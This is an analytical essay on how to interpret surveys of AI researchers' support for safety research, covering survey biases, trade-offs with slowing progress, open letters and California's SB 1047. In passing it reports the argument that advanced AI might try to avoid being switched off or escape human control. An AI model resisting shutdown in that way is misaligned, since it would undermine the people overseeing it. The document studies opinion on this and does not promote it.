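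Dietterich's proposal fits the argument about the value of information. Research that replaced guesses about p and r with evidence would help a government decide which expensive measures to adopt, so it would be worth funding whether the estimates went up or down. It would also partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the probabilities have no foundation, though they doubt that evidence will ever settle the differences between the two camps. Dietterich also wanted to assess benefits along with risks, which is relevant because the harm from a delay is largely that people would have to wait for those benefits. Although he declined the questionnaire, he may well have agreed with its most popular answer, since some of the research he asked for could count as AI safety research under the survey's broad definition.

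## Why agreement in a survey can be cheap

A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely can have good reasons for supporting safety research, but she can choose "more" on a questionnaire without them. The answer requires no sacrifice and sounds responsible. It can also mean different things to different respondents because the question leaves much undefined. Any of these weaknesses could have inflated the 70% support for more safety research in 2023, though the available data put tighter limits on some of these effects than on others.

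### No budget to balance

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could answer "more" without saying what should get less. Polls on public spending have long had the same weakness. Since the 1970s, NORC at the University of Chicago has asked American adults in its General Social Survey whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Majorities regularly say "too little" about education and health, yet many respondents also say their income tax is too high.

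The spending polls also give a reason not to dismiss such answers. Few Americans want more money for foreign aid or space exploration, so people don't say "more" to everything just because they have no budget to balance. AI researchers had no budget to balance in 2016 either, yet only 49% of them wanted more safety research, according to Grace and colleagues. The missing budget may have inflated the figures for both years, but it can't by itself explain a rise of 21 points between them.

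Some respondents may have taken the word "prioritize" to imply a trade-off, since raising one priority means lowering another. Those who did were agreeing in principle to give something up, but not anything specific. The same researchers disagreed widely about the pace of AI development, where going slower means waiting longer for the benefits.

Economists have measured how much people overstate what they would pay for something when the payment is hypothetical. They ask people what they would pay for a good, often one with no market price such as a cleaner river, and compare the answers with what people pay when the money is real. They call the excess hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001) pooled such experiments in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three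 on average. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) used only studies that asked for the hypothetical and real payments in the same way. They found a smaller gap, with a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35, although a few studies had far larger ratios.

These are ratios between sums of money, so dividing the 70% by 1.35 or 3 would not correct it. A respondent who would really give up only a third of what she imagines still wants more safety research, so her answer is correct. Hypothetical bias makes her answer wrong only if she would give up nothing in a real choice. The bias is therefore a bigger problem for claims about how much extra safety research the profession wants than for the claim that most of the profession wants some.

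### An unstated starting point

Respondents had to compare the priority they want safety research to have with its current priority, which the question did not state. Suppose two researchers both want a tenth of all AI research to go to safety. The one who believes the share is now 2% will answer "much more", while the one who believes it is 15% will answer "less".

People can be very wrong about a baseline. In polls during the 2010s, KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found that people guessed on average that foreign aid made up around a quarter of the federal budget, when the true share was about 1%. When interviewers told them the true figure, the proportion who thought the country spent too much on aid fell by about half.

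AI researchers know their field far better than most voters know the federal budget, but many of them know little about its safety branch. In Field's survey, 33% of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only its name, and 63% of the academics were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight. People who do not know what a research area studies are unlikely to know how many people work in it, and they may ask for more research because they assume hardly anyone is doing it.

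Unfamiliarity this common could not explain the whole majority. If 33% of the AI Impacts respondents were just as unfamiliar with the alignment problem and all of them wanted more safety research, about 55% of the others must also have wanted more for the total to reach 70%. Field recruited a small sample in a different way, so the 55% is only a rough guide. Those others could also be wrong about the baseline, since a person can understand the alignment problem without knowing how much money goes into it.

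AI Impacts tested its questions by having trial respondents explain aloud what they thought each one meant. Similar interviews could show what people have in mind when they read "currently prioritized". A simpler test would be to tell a random half of the respondents roughly how much safety research exists and see whether fewer of them ask for more.

### A definition with something for everyone

The four examples of safety research that every respondent read have little in common. A computer scientist who wants mathematical proof that aircraft software works may have no interest in existential risk, and an economist may think of policy research that involves no danger. Either could answer "more" because they support just one of the examples.

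A small amount of support for each part can add up to a large majority for the whole. If each of the four examples appealed to only 26% of respondents, and these preferences were independent, 70% would like at least one of them (1 − 0.74⁴ = 0.70). In practice, people who like one example tend to like others, so if respondents support the whole whenever they like any part of it, each example would need more than 26% support to reach that 70%. A broad definition can also reduce support. A respondent who wants more work on interpretability but thinks research on long-term existential risks is a waste of money may answer "about the same".

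The 2024 results show that many supporters had something other than catastrophe in mind. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, but only 43% thought a catastrophe caused by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Even if everyone in that 43% wanted more research, the other 29 points, about two fifths of the supporters, came from people who were less concerned. Many more respondents, 83%, were seriously concerned about false information. The supporters who were less concerned about catastrophe can sincerely want research on problems like deepfakes, but their answers don't count as support for research on catastrophic risk.

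In 2023, half of the 1,329 respondents read the extra example on bias, which allows a small test of the definition's breadth. The example shifted the average answer by only 0.03 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the true difference could be as large as about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move the share wanting more by some five percentage points. So the example did not bring in a large new group of supporters who care only about fairness.

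The definition's breadth may still affect how much support it gets. The general definition was already wide enough to cover bias, so many respondents may have counted it as safety research without being told. The other four examples were already varied, so a fifth could hardly broaden the list much. The extra example may also have attracted as many respondents as it put off. A better experiment would narrow the definition by showing each of four random groups only one of the original examples. With 1,329 respondents, each group would have about 330 members, enough to estimate its support to within about five points. If support were 75% for formal verification and 40% for existential-risk research, the headline figure would be a poor measure of support for the latter.

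### The habit of agreeing

Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser (1981) demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* with two opposite statements about crime. About 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and 57% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse. Some people must therefore have been ready to agree with either statement.

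The AI Impacts question on safety research contains no statement to agree with, so acquiescence cannot directly inflate the 70%. A related habit, favouring one end of a scale, might have some influence. Showing half the sample the options in reverse order would detect it.

Field's survey is more vulnerable to people agreeing with whatever they read, because it did ask for agreement. But Field deliberately included statements on both sides, so we can test for this. Only 17% of respondents agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", so at most 17% could have agreed with everything. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 60% of respondents agreed with that statement without agreeing with everything. Sampling error in a group of 111 could move that figure by about ten points.

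The test is weaker evidence against a milder form of acquiescence, in which people agree only when they have no firm opinion. If everyone who didn't hold a view had the same chance of agreeing with it anyway, that chance could be at most 17%, or more people would have called safety work wasteful. At 17%, about 72% of respondents would really agree that researchers should be concerned, and acquiescence would have added only five points.

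The chance of agreeing out of habit probably differs between statements. It's much easier to agree that experts "should be concerned" about something than to accuse colleagues of wasting time. The accusation also has two parts, so a respondent who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay has a reason to reject it. Both differences would keep the 17% low and leave room for more acquiescence in the 77%. But a strong habit of agreeing would have made the same people more likely to agree with both sceptical and worried statements. Field found that respondents tended to favour one set or the other, which suggests that most of them paid attention to the statements' content.

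There is no such check for the specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed. Those specialists rated one recommended safety practice after another, so acquiescence had more chance to build up.

### Answers that look responsible

Social desirability is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. In the classic example, more people tell interviewers after an election that they voted than official records show. Few engineers would tell a stranger that bridges get too many inspections, and AI researchers may feel a similar pressure to say they favour safety.

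Field's opposed statements cannot rule out that respondents were trying to look good. Someone who wants to appear responsible will say that researchers should worry about catastrophe and will also deny that safety work wastes time. Both answers favour safety, so we would expect this motive to produce a gap like the one between 77% and 17%.

Both the AI Impacts survey and Field's were conducted online, which makes strong pressure on respondents less likely. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) used an indirect question that hid each person's answer from the researchers. It lowered the share of people who claimed to have voted in a telephone survey, but not in online surveys. AI Impacts also promised, in the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), to keep responses anonymous in the published results, and Field told participants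 that the survey collected no personal information.

The AI Impacts promise covered only publication, and the same introduction named Katja Grace as the person who would control the data. A respondent who knew her work on AI risk might have wanted to please her, or at least to avoid seeming careless. The team's experiments with different logos and affiliations measured whether people replied, not what they said.

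Still, many respondents gave answers that safety researchers would dislike, so clearly not everyone was trying to sound concerned. More than two fifths of Field's sample called catastrophic risks overstated, and some wrote blunt comments on the texts Field had given them. One complained that the United States was copying the "incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" in restricting AI, and another said the argument they had read showed the "same bullshit thinking" as the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

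Social desirability bias would have to be strong to create the majority for safety research by itself. If only 50% of the AI Impacts respondents truly wanted more of it, rather than the 70% who said so, then two in five of those who did not want more would have said that they did. That is a lot of misreporting for a questionnaire completed without an interviewer, though nobody can rule it out from the published results.

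The timing of the answers also counts against pressure from the public debate as an explanation for the support. In the year before the 2023 survey, many well-known researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, which could have made support for safety more respectable. The letters seem to have made little difference, because support was already almost as high in 2022, before either appeared.

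It is unclear which answer looks better to other AI researchers. Many of them regard talk of extinction as unscientific, and a respondent who works with them may be embarrassed to seem worried. Social desirability could then lead respondents to understate their estimates of catastrophe, to avoid sounding credulous, and to overstate their support for safety research, which sounds prudent. Some worried supporters would appear to think catastrophe unlikely, making that combination of views look more common than it is.

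### Researchers who might receive the money

A call for society to prioritise a kind of AI research is partly a call to fund AI researchers. Interpretability and formal verification are established academic subjects, and people who work on them could hope for grants if society prioritised them. These researchers may believe the work is important, but they would have a reason to say so even if they did not.

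In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes*, Sears and Funk (1991) reviewed research on American public opinion and concluded that material self-interest generally has weak effects on people's policy views, except where the stakes are large and clear. Research funding may be an exception for people who depend on grants, although the AI Impacts question doesn't mention grants or money.

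Specialists in AI safety have the most obvious stake in more safety research, but there are too few of them to account for the result. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the AI safety community's share of respondents, because nearly all members of that community would give that answer. Even if the whole 10.3% wanted more safety research, about 67% of the other respondents must have wanted it too.

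More people could gain, because the definition is so broad. Some researchers who study interpretability or bias would benefit from a higher priority for safety even if they haven't thought much about smarter-than-human machines. But support among the remaining researchers would fall to 50% only if these beneficiaries made up 40% of the sample and all of them wanted safety to have a higher priority. A 40% share seems too high for 2023, even on a generous count.

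Other researchers, such as those who design faster image generators, might lose funding if funders gave safety a higher priority within a fixed budget. Because the question specified no budget, whether self-interest raises or lowers total support depends on whether respondents imagined new money or a new division of existing money. The 2023 survey also asked which area of AI respondents had worked in longest. Comparing support across those areas would show whether researchers likely to gain funding are much keener than those likely to lose it.

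### Questions that would separate the causes

The easiest improvement would be to ask the same question about other fields, such as how much society should prioritise research on robotics, computer vision or batteries, compared with now. If about 70% of respondents wanted more of each, the figure for safety would show little beyond a general liking for research. If only 30% did, safety would stand out, as education stands out from foreign aid in the American polls.

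Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to compare a problem described by Stuart Russell, that of AI following its instructions too literally, with other problems in AI. Most had called it at least very important, but they did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on than the alternatives. Perhaps people readily call a problem important but are more selective when they have to compare it with others. A less cynical explanation is that researchers may have thought the problem mattered enormously but doubted that anyone could make progress on it yet. In the same survey, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. The question also concerned a single problem, so we can't infer from it how researchers would rank safety research as a whole.

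Specialists have also faced some mild constraints in surveys. Uuk and colleagues had their experts choose ten measures from 27. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and national security named the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities for making AI secure. Separate rankings are useful because a worthy project may be a poor use of money. But these experts already worked on the problem, and they were choosing among ways to make AI secure without having to weigh security against anything else.

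Asking respondents to divide 100 points among improving AI's abilities, several kinds of safety research and other parts of computer science would force that choice. AI researchers can evidently handle this format, since nearly all of them answered the question on long-run impact, which used it. People tend to give something to every category listed, so four safety categories would probably collect more points in total than one. Different respondents should therefore see different lists.

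A choice experiment would measure how support changes when the money has to come from other AI grants. Researchers might ask a third of respondents whether they favour doubling public spending on AI safety research, without mentioning where the money comes from. They could tell another third that it would come from a 5% cut in other AI grants, and the rest that the cut would be 20%. With 1,329 respondents, a fall in support of more than about six percentage points between two versions would be unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, the threshold would be about ten points. If these respondents stopped supporting the increase at the 5% cut while the others still favoured it, their support would be real but weak, as the break-even formula predicts for people who expect less benefit. Because the cuts would be hypothetical, even these answers would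 probably overstate support somewhat.

Respondents who want to look responsible can also do so when allocating a budget, so measuring social desirability bias requires a different design. In a list experiment, half the sample sees three fields of research and reports only how many deserve a higher priority, not which ones. The other half sees the same three plus AI safety. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% must want a higher priority for AI safety, and nobody has revealed a personal opinion. Comparing that 60% with the share who say so when asked directly would show how many people say one thing openly and another in private.

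This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the number of fields people choose has a standard deviation of about 0.9, a list experiment with 1,329 respondents has a margin of error of about ten points, and about fifteen within the group below 5%. An experiment of this size could detect that most of a reported majority were only pretending to agree, but it would miss a modest exaggeration of support.

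Neither the 2023 AI Impacts survey nor Field's measured support for safety research with a fixed budget, a stated cost or a list experiment. AI Impacts could go further and use real money with few changes. It already offers each respondent $50, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate. A future round could let respondents give part of the $50 to AI safety research, to another field of science or to nobody. A small gift would be a poor measure of what someone thinks society should do, since people who want governments to fund research may see no reason to pay for it themselves. But giving up $20 for safety research would show more than a willingness to agree when agreement costs nothing.

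## What happens to support when safety has a cost

Support for AI safety falls when a question mentions something people would have to give up. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority, but only 35% preferred slower progress in AI. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely can sincerely want more safety research and still think a slowdown would sacrifice too much.

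### Trade-offs in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Grace and colleagues report that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents chose a faster rate (39%) than a slower one (35%).

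At least half of the 70% who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress. Those who did want slower progress would make up only half of that group even if all of them wanted more safety research. At least about 9% of all respondents must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress. These minimums are estimates because AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of its sample.

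Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". This removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful companies or countries would fall behind careless ones. The 65% who did not choose slower progress presumably had other reasons, such as not wanting to wait for better medicines or doubting that a delay would make AI safer. Fewer people might have chosen "slower" if the question had been about their own country slowing down alone.

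Among researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, at least 44% did not prefer slower progress. The totals don't show how many of the rest did, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

The questions on Stuart Russell's problem of over-literal AI involved a different trade-off, between working on that problem today and working on other problems in AI. In 2023, 54% of respondents rated it at least very important, including 13% who put it among the most important problems in the field. But, as in 2022, respondents did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on the others.

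Researchers can call a problem important without valuing other problems less, but working on Russell's problem leaves them less time for the others. Someone who answers "as valuable" has no reason to move colleagues to it from other work, though she might still want society to fund additional researchers. The comparison is also demanding, because most problems in a field cannot be more valuable than most of the others. Ranking equal to problems whose solutions would be useful now is therefore a fairly good result for a problem that concerns future systems.

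### Slowing down and stopping

In the 2024 London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured rapid development (Tech Brew, 2025). This is a weaker test of support for a slowdown than the AI Impacts question, because someone content with the current pace can also object to going as fast as possible.

Most of the London survey respondents who opposed rapid AI development were not mainly worried about extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of all respondents were most worried about an existential threat. A broader count, which includes alignment, control and disempowerment, comes to 8.4%. Even if everyone in that group opposed rapid development, about four fifths of the opponents must have had a different main worry.

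A newer but much smaller survey found more support for slowing down. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The percentages fit 102 people answering this question, 20 of whom gave some other answer.

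*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) states that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, based on the first two groups' combined 55%. With 102 answers, the margin of sampling error is about ten points either way, so the survey cannot establish a majority among AI researchers. Fewer than one in six chose the pause, the more demanding measure.

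Respondents had to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. This is a wider group than AI Impacts invited, which was researchers who had published at six leading venues. Playtech reports that 43.7% of respondents came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, but it gives no response rate and does not explain how Cybernews found them. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* notes that the results came amid growing tension over AI safety, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about human extinction. People alarmed by the news may have been more willing to take part.

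The table compares the answers that cost respondents nothing with those that imply a delay.

| Answer | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give safety research more priority | AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | AI Impacts, 2023 | 54% |
| AI progress should be somewhat or much slower | AI Impacts, 2023 | 35% |
| AI progress should be much slower | AI Impacts, 2023 | 5% |
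| Companies should slow or pause frontier development | Cybernews, 2026 | 55% |
| Companies should pause frontier development | Cybernews, 2026 | 16% |

Support falls within each survey as the measure becomes more drastic. The 20-point gap between the surveys on slowing down is harder to interpret. Researchers may have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys, but Cybernews also asked specifically about the most advanced systems, which many people would be more willing to slow down than AI in general.

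In the Cybernews survey, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy. Neither Alliancy nor Playtech breaks down the answers on pace by this estimate or by whether respondents expected AI to be good for humanity. Even if everyone who gave 10% or more wanted to slow or pause, they would not account for all of the 55% who did, so at least one in ten of the remaining respondents must have wanted to as well. The survey was so small that this minimum could easily be zero among researchers in general.

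Playtech also reports that 20.4% of respondents named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, behind misuse by people (37.9%) and structural effects such as concentrated power (28.2%). At least 35 of the 56 people who wanted to slow or pause must therefore have named something other than misalignment. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that AI will escape human control can still want time to prepare for cyberattacks.

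### What researchers do with their own time

Many researchers who agree with an argument about AI risk do not act on it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, whose interviews supplied the statements in Field's survey, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) examined who accepted two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will be dangerous because they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates also asked the researchers whether they would work on alignment.

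Gates concluded that researchers' willingness to work on alignment was a poor measure of their sympathy for the arguments. Researchers who called the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often that work is cited, but willingness to work on alignment did not vary with h-index. Academics and people in industry were about equally sympathetic to the arguments, but academics were somewhat more willing to do the research.

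Practical obstacles could explain much of the gap. Gates suspects that many interviewees took the question to be whether they were free to take on a related project close to their existing work. They wanted to hear about specific research directions that suited their interests and skills. A computer-vision researcher with a grant to finish may find the arguments convincing and still have no obvious way to act on them. Interest in doing alignment research was also higher among researchers who expected human-level AI sooner.

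Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask what had changed, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. This may be chance, since the group is only about a dozen people, but it is a reason for caution about using stated intentions to predict behaviour.

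The follow-up may exaggerate both kinds of change. Gates was asking about the effect of Gates's own interviews, so some people may have wanted to be polite. "New actions" could also mean something as small as reading a paper. But half a year is a short time to change a research programme, so some interviewees may have acted later.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that only about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Its definition of safety was broad, including topics such as fairness and interpretability as well as the control of advanced systems. The estimate covers the years just before the 2023 survey, in which researchers asked for more safety research, and the share may have changed since.

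The 70% of researchers who support more safety work may mean what they say, even though only 2% of papers are about safety. Suppose all of them wanted that share to triple, to 6%. If the share of researchers working on safety matches the share of papers, only four in every hundred researchers would need to change subject. The other 96 could continue their current work and still consistently want society to do more. The people best suited to move are those with the right skills and freedom, and most supporters may reasonably think they are not among them.

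Wanting society to act is also different from acting alone. A person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because her own payment would achieve little and would not oblige anyone else to pay. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a promising project for safety work sets back only her own career, while everyone shares the benefit. If researchers change their behaviour only slightly, that is therefore weak evidence that their survey answers were false.

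### Open letters and companies that wait for each other

Signing a public statement is riskier than answering a survey question, particularly when the signatory's employer might dislike it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. Developing the ability to slow down, which is all they asked for, would require much less sacrifice than an actual slowdown.

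The letter doesn't include an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a signatory's estimate can't be inferred from their signature. A researcher who puts the chance at 2% could sign because having the option to slow down has little downside, while a colleague who puts it at 40% could sign because she expects to need that option soon. Another colleague at 40% might refuse because the request is too weak. Signatories may also care more about the quality of the policy than the size of the risk. According to one comment published with the letter, a bad implementation could make things worse.

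According to the statement, the lack of restraint so far is due to competition, which puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. All the companies may therefore agree that a slowdown would make AI safer while none wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

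Companies do sometimes accept the cost of safety. In 2026 OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez calls the decision expensive and admirable but doubts that such voluntary restraint is enough.

Competition changes what a safety measure achieves as well as what it costs. If one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the pause removes little of the risk, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is much higher than for a pause that binds everyone. A researcher could therefore oppose a pause at her own company and support an international agreement to pause without changing her estimate of how likely catastrophe is. If a survey's only question is whether "AI" should slow down, its results can't distinguish between these two positions.

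### Laws that require testing

In 2024 California nearly made testing a legal duty. Senate Bill 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether such a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

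Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. All three have warned publicly about extinction, and Hinton has put its probability at 10% to 20%. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it, although several of those companies had lobbied against it or asked for changes.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the image dataset ImageNet, opposed the bill in *Fortune* in August 2024. She supported AI legislation in general, but this bill could hold the original developer responsible for what others did with a model, and she thought nobody could foresee every misuse. She expected the shutdown requirement to discourage companies from sharing models openly, which would hurt universities that cannot afford to train their own. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

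Li's later work shows that she was not against testing. After the veto, Newsom asked her and two colleagues to lead a group on policy for frontier models. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, third-party risk assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. In a survey, Li would presumably have supported third-party testing but opposed Senate Bill 1047.

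Yann LeCun, who also opposed the bill, has long argued that governments should regulate products and leave research and development alone. On that view, the law could reasonably require tests for an AI system that controls a car, but not for a general model that somebody might later put in one. Supporters of the bill could answer that some dangers, such as help with making a weapon, come from the general model whatever product it is used in. The two sides disagreed about the stage at which legal duties should apply, and someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could take either side.

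In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to summarise the results when they release a new model and to report serious incidents. It doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits. The law relies more on disclosure, which is cheaper for developers but leaves them freer to choose weak tests.

The dispute continued at the national level in 2026. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Donald Trump signed executive orders to limit state regulation and chose a voluntary partnership over a strict industry-wide mandate. Under the partnership, developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Narayanan and Kapoor had opposed compulsory licences but considered this kind of voluntary testing a fairly mild measure.

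TVW quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. For him, regulation carries a danger that he considers more serious than an AI takeover, as well as the expense of running tests. Someone who shares his view could favour testing by many independent groups but oppose a law that lets a few companies or agencies decide which models the public may use.

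A voluntary scheme avoids some of these burdens but brings less benefit, because the companies most likely to take part are those that already care about safety, and a company under pressure from a rival can withdraw. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely still has a reason to want compulsory testing if she expects companies to cut corners, but she has no reason to accept the extra burdens of a law if she expects voluntary testing to work as well.

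In the argument over Senate Bill 1047, the best-known supporters were more worried about extinction than LeCun was, which fits the idea that people who think catastrophe more likely will give up more for safety. But these are a few famous people who chose to speak out, and their positions on the law may have causes other than their estimates of catastrophe. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly, and Li founded an AI company in 2024. Both had made similar arguments in their academic work and public statements, so it would be unfair to reduce their positions to self-interest.

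### Two explanations for the same fall

If support for a safety measure falls when the measure demands more sacrifice, researchers may have agreed to it only because it required little of them. They may also have supported it after careful thought, because they consider the danger real but improbable and weigh it against the sacrifice. Under either explanation, we would expect less support for a pause than for research.

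The second explanation can easily be made to fit the 2023 totals. Suppose every respondent thought a slowdown worthwhile only if the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 10%. The 38% who gave such an estimate would then have preferred slower progress, which is close to the actual figure of 35%. But a cut-off of 5% would have predicted 58%, and the survey gives no reason to choose 10% instead. The people who wanted slower progress also may not be the same people who gave high estimates.

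Grace and colleagues' public data could show whether researchers' catastrophe estimates are related to the pace of progress they prefer. If the two are unrelated, about 38% of those who preferred slower progress should have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with all of them if everyone followed the 10% rule. A figure well above 38% would suggest that estimates and willingness to accept a delay are connected, but it would not prove that respondents had weighed the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks. A generally anxious person might give a high estimate and dislike rapid change without connecting the two.

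The 2022 AI Impacts data contain a hint of a connection. Gates notes that early-career researchers seemed more concerned on three questions, one about spending on safety research and two about the chance of bad outcomes. But these are differences between groups, and the questions did not ask what respondents would give up for safety, so the results help little in choosing between the explanations.

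A better test would vary both the effectiveness and the cost of a measure. The table uses invented figures to show what each explanation predicts for a sample in which 42% of people put the probability of catastrophe below 5%, as in 2023.

| Version of the question | Careful weighing: below 5% | Careful weighing: 5% or more | Careful weighing: everyone | Cheap agreement: below 5% | Cheap agreement: 5% or more | Cheap agreement: everyone |
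|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated cost | 60% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 77% | 70% |
| High cost, small cut in risk | 15% | 46% | 33% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| High cost, large cut in risk | 40% | 66% | 55% | 23% | 40% | 33% |

In the first two rows, both explanations give the same totals but split them differently between the groups. If respondents weigh costs and benefits carefully, support falls by 45 points among low-probability respondents and 31 points among the others, because the people who expect the least benefit are the first to withdraw support when the cost is high. If respondents agreed only because agreeing was easy, support falls by 37 points in both groups.

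However, the faster fall in support does not prove that people who think catastrophe unlikely are weighing the tradeoffs carefully. They have less reason to hold a firm opinion on safety, so they may be more likely to agree with safety practices without much thought. If so, their support would fall faster even if they never weighed the tradeoffs.

The third row is more informative. A respondent who opposed an expensive measure because it achieved too little should reconsider if it achieves much more, but one who supported safety only for appearance's sake has no new reason to support the measure, which is just as expensive as before. The size of the change can also be tested, because the break-even calculation multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the share of that risk the measure removes. Leaving ordinary benefits aside, someone who puts the probability at 1% and believes a measure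 would remove half the risk should value it as much as someone who puts it at 10% and believes the measure would remove a twentieth.

Few people would follow the arithmetic that closely, and some would not believe the effectiveness they were told. Others might favour the more effective version because it sounds more sensible. The experiment should therefore include one measure that is effective against catastrophe but has no other benefits, and another that mainly prevents fraud or cyberattacks. Respondents who think catastrophe unlikely and are weighing costs should respond much more strongly to the second measure than to the first.

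An experiment would also detect the effect of effectiveness more easily than the difference between the groups. If researchers gave each of the three versions in the table to a third of a sample of 1,329, the margin of error on the overall rise from 33% to 55% would be about six points. The margin on the 14-point difference between the two groups' falls in support would be about twelve points, so an experiment of that size might not detect it.
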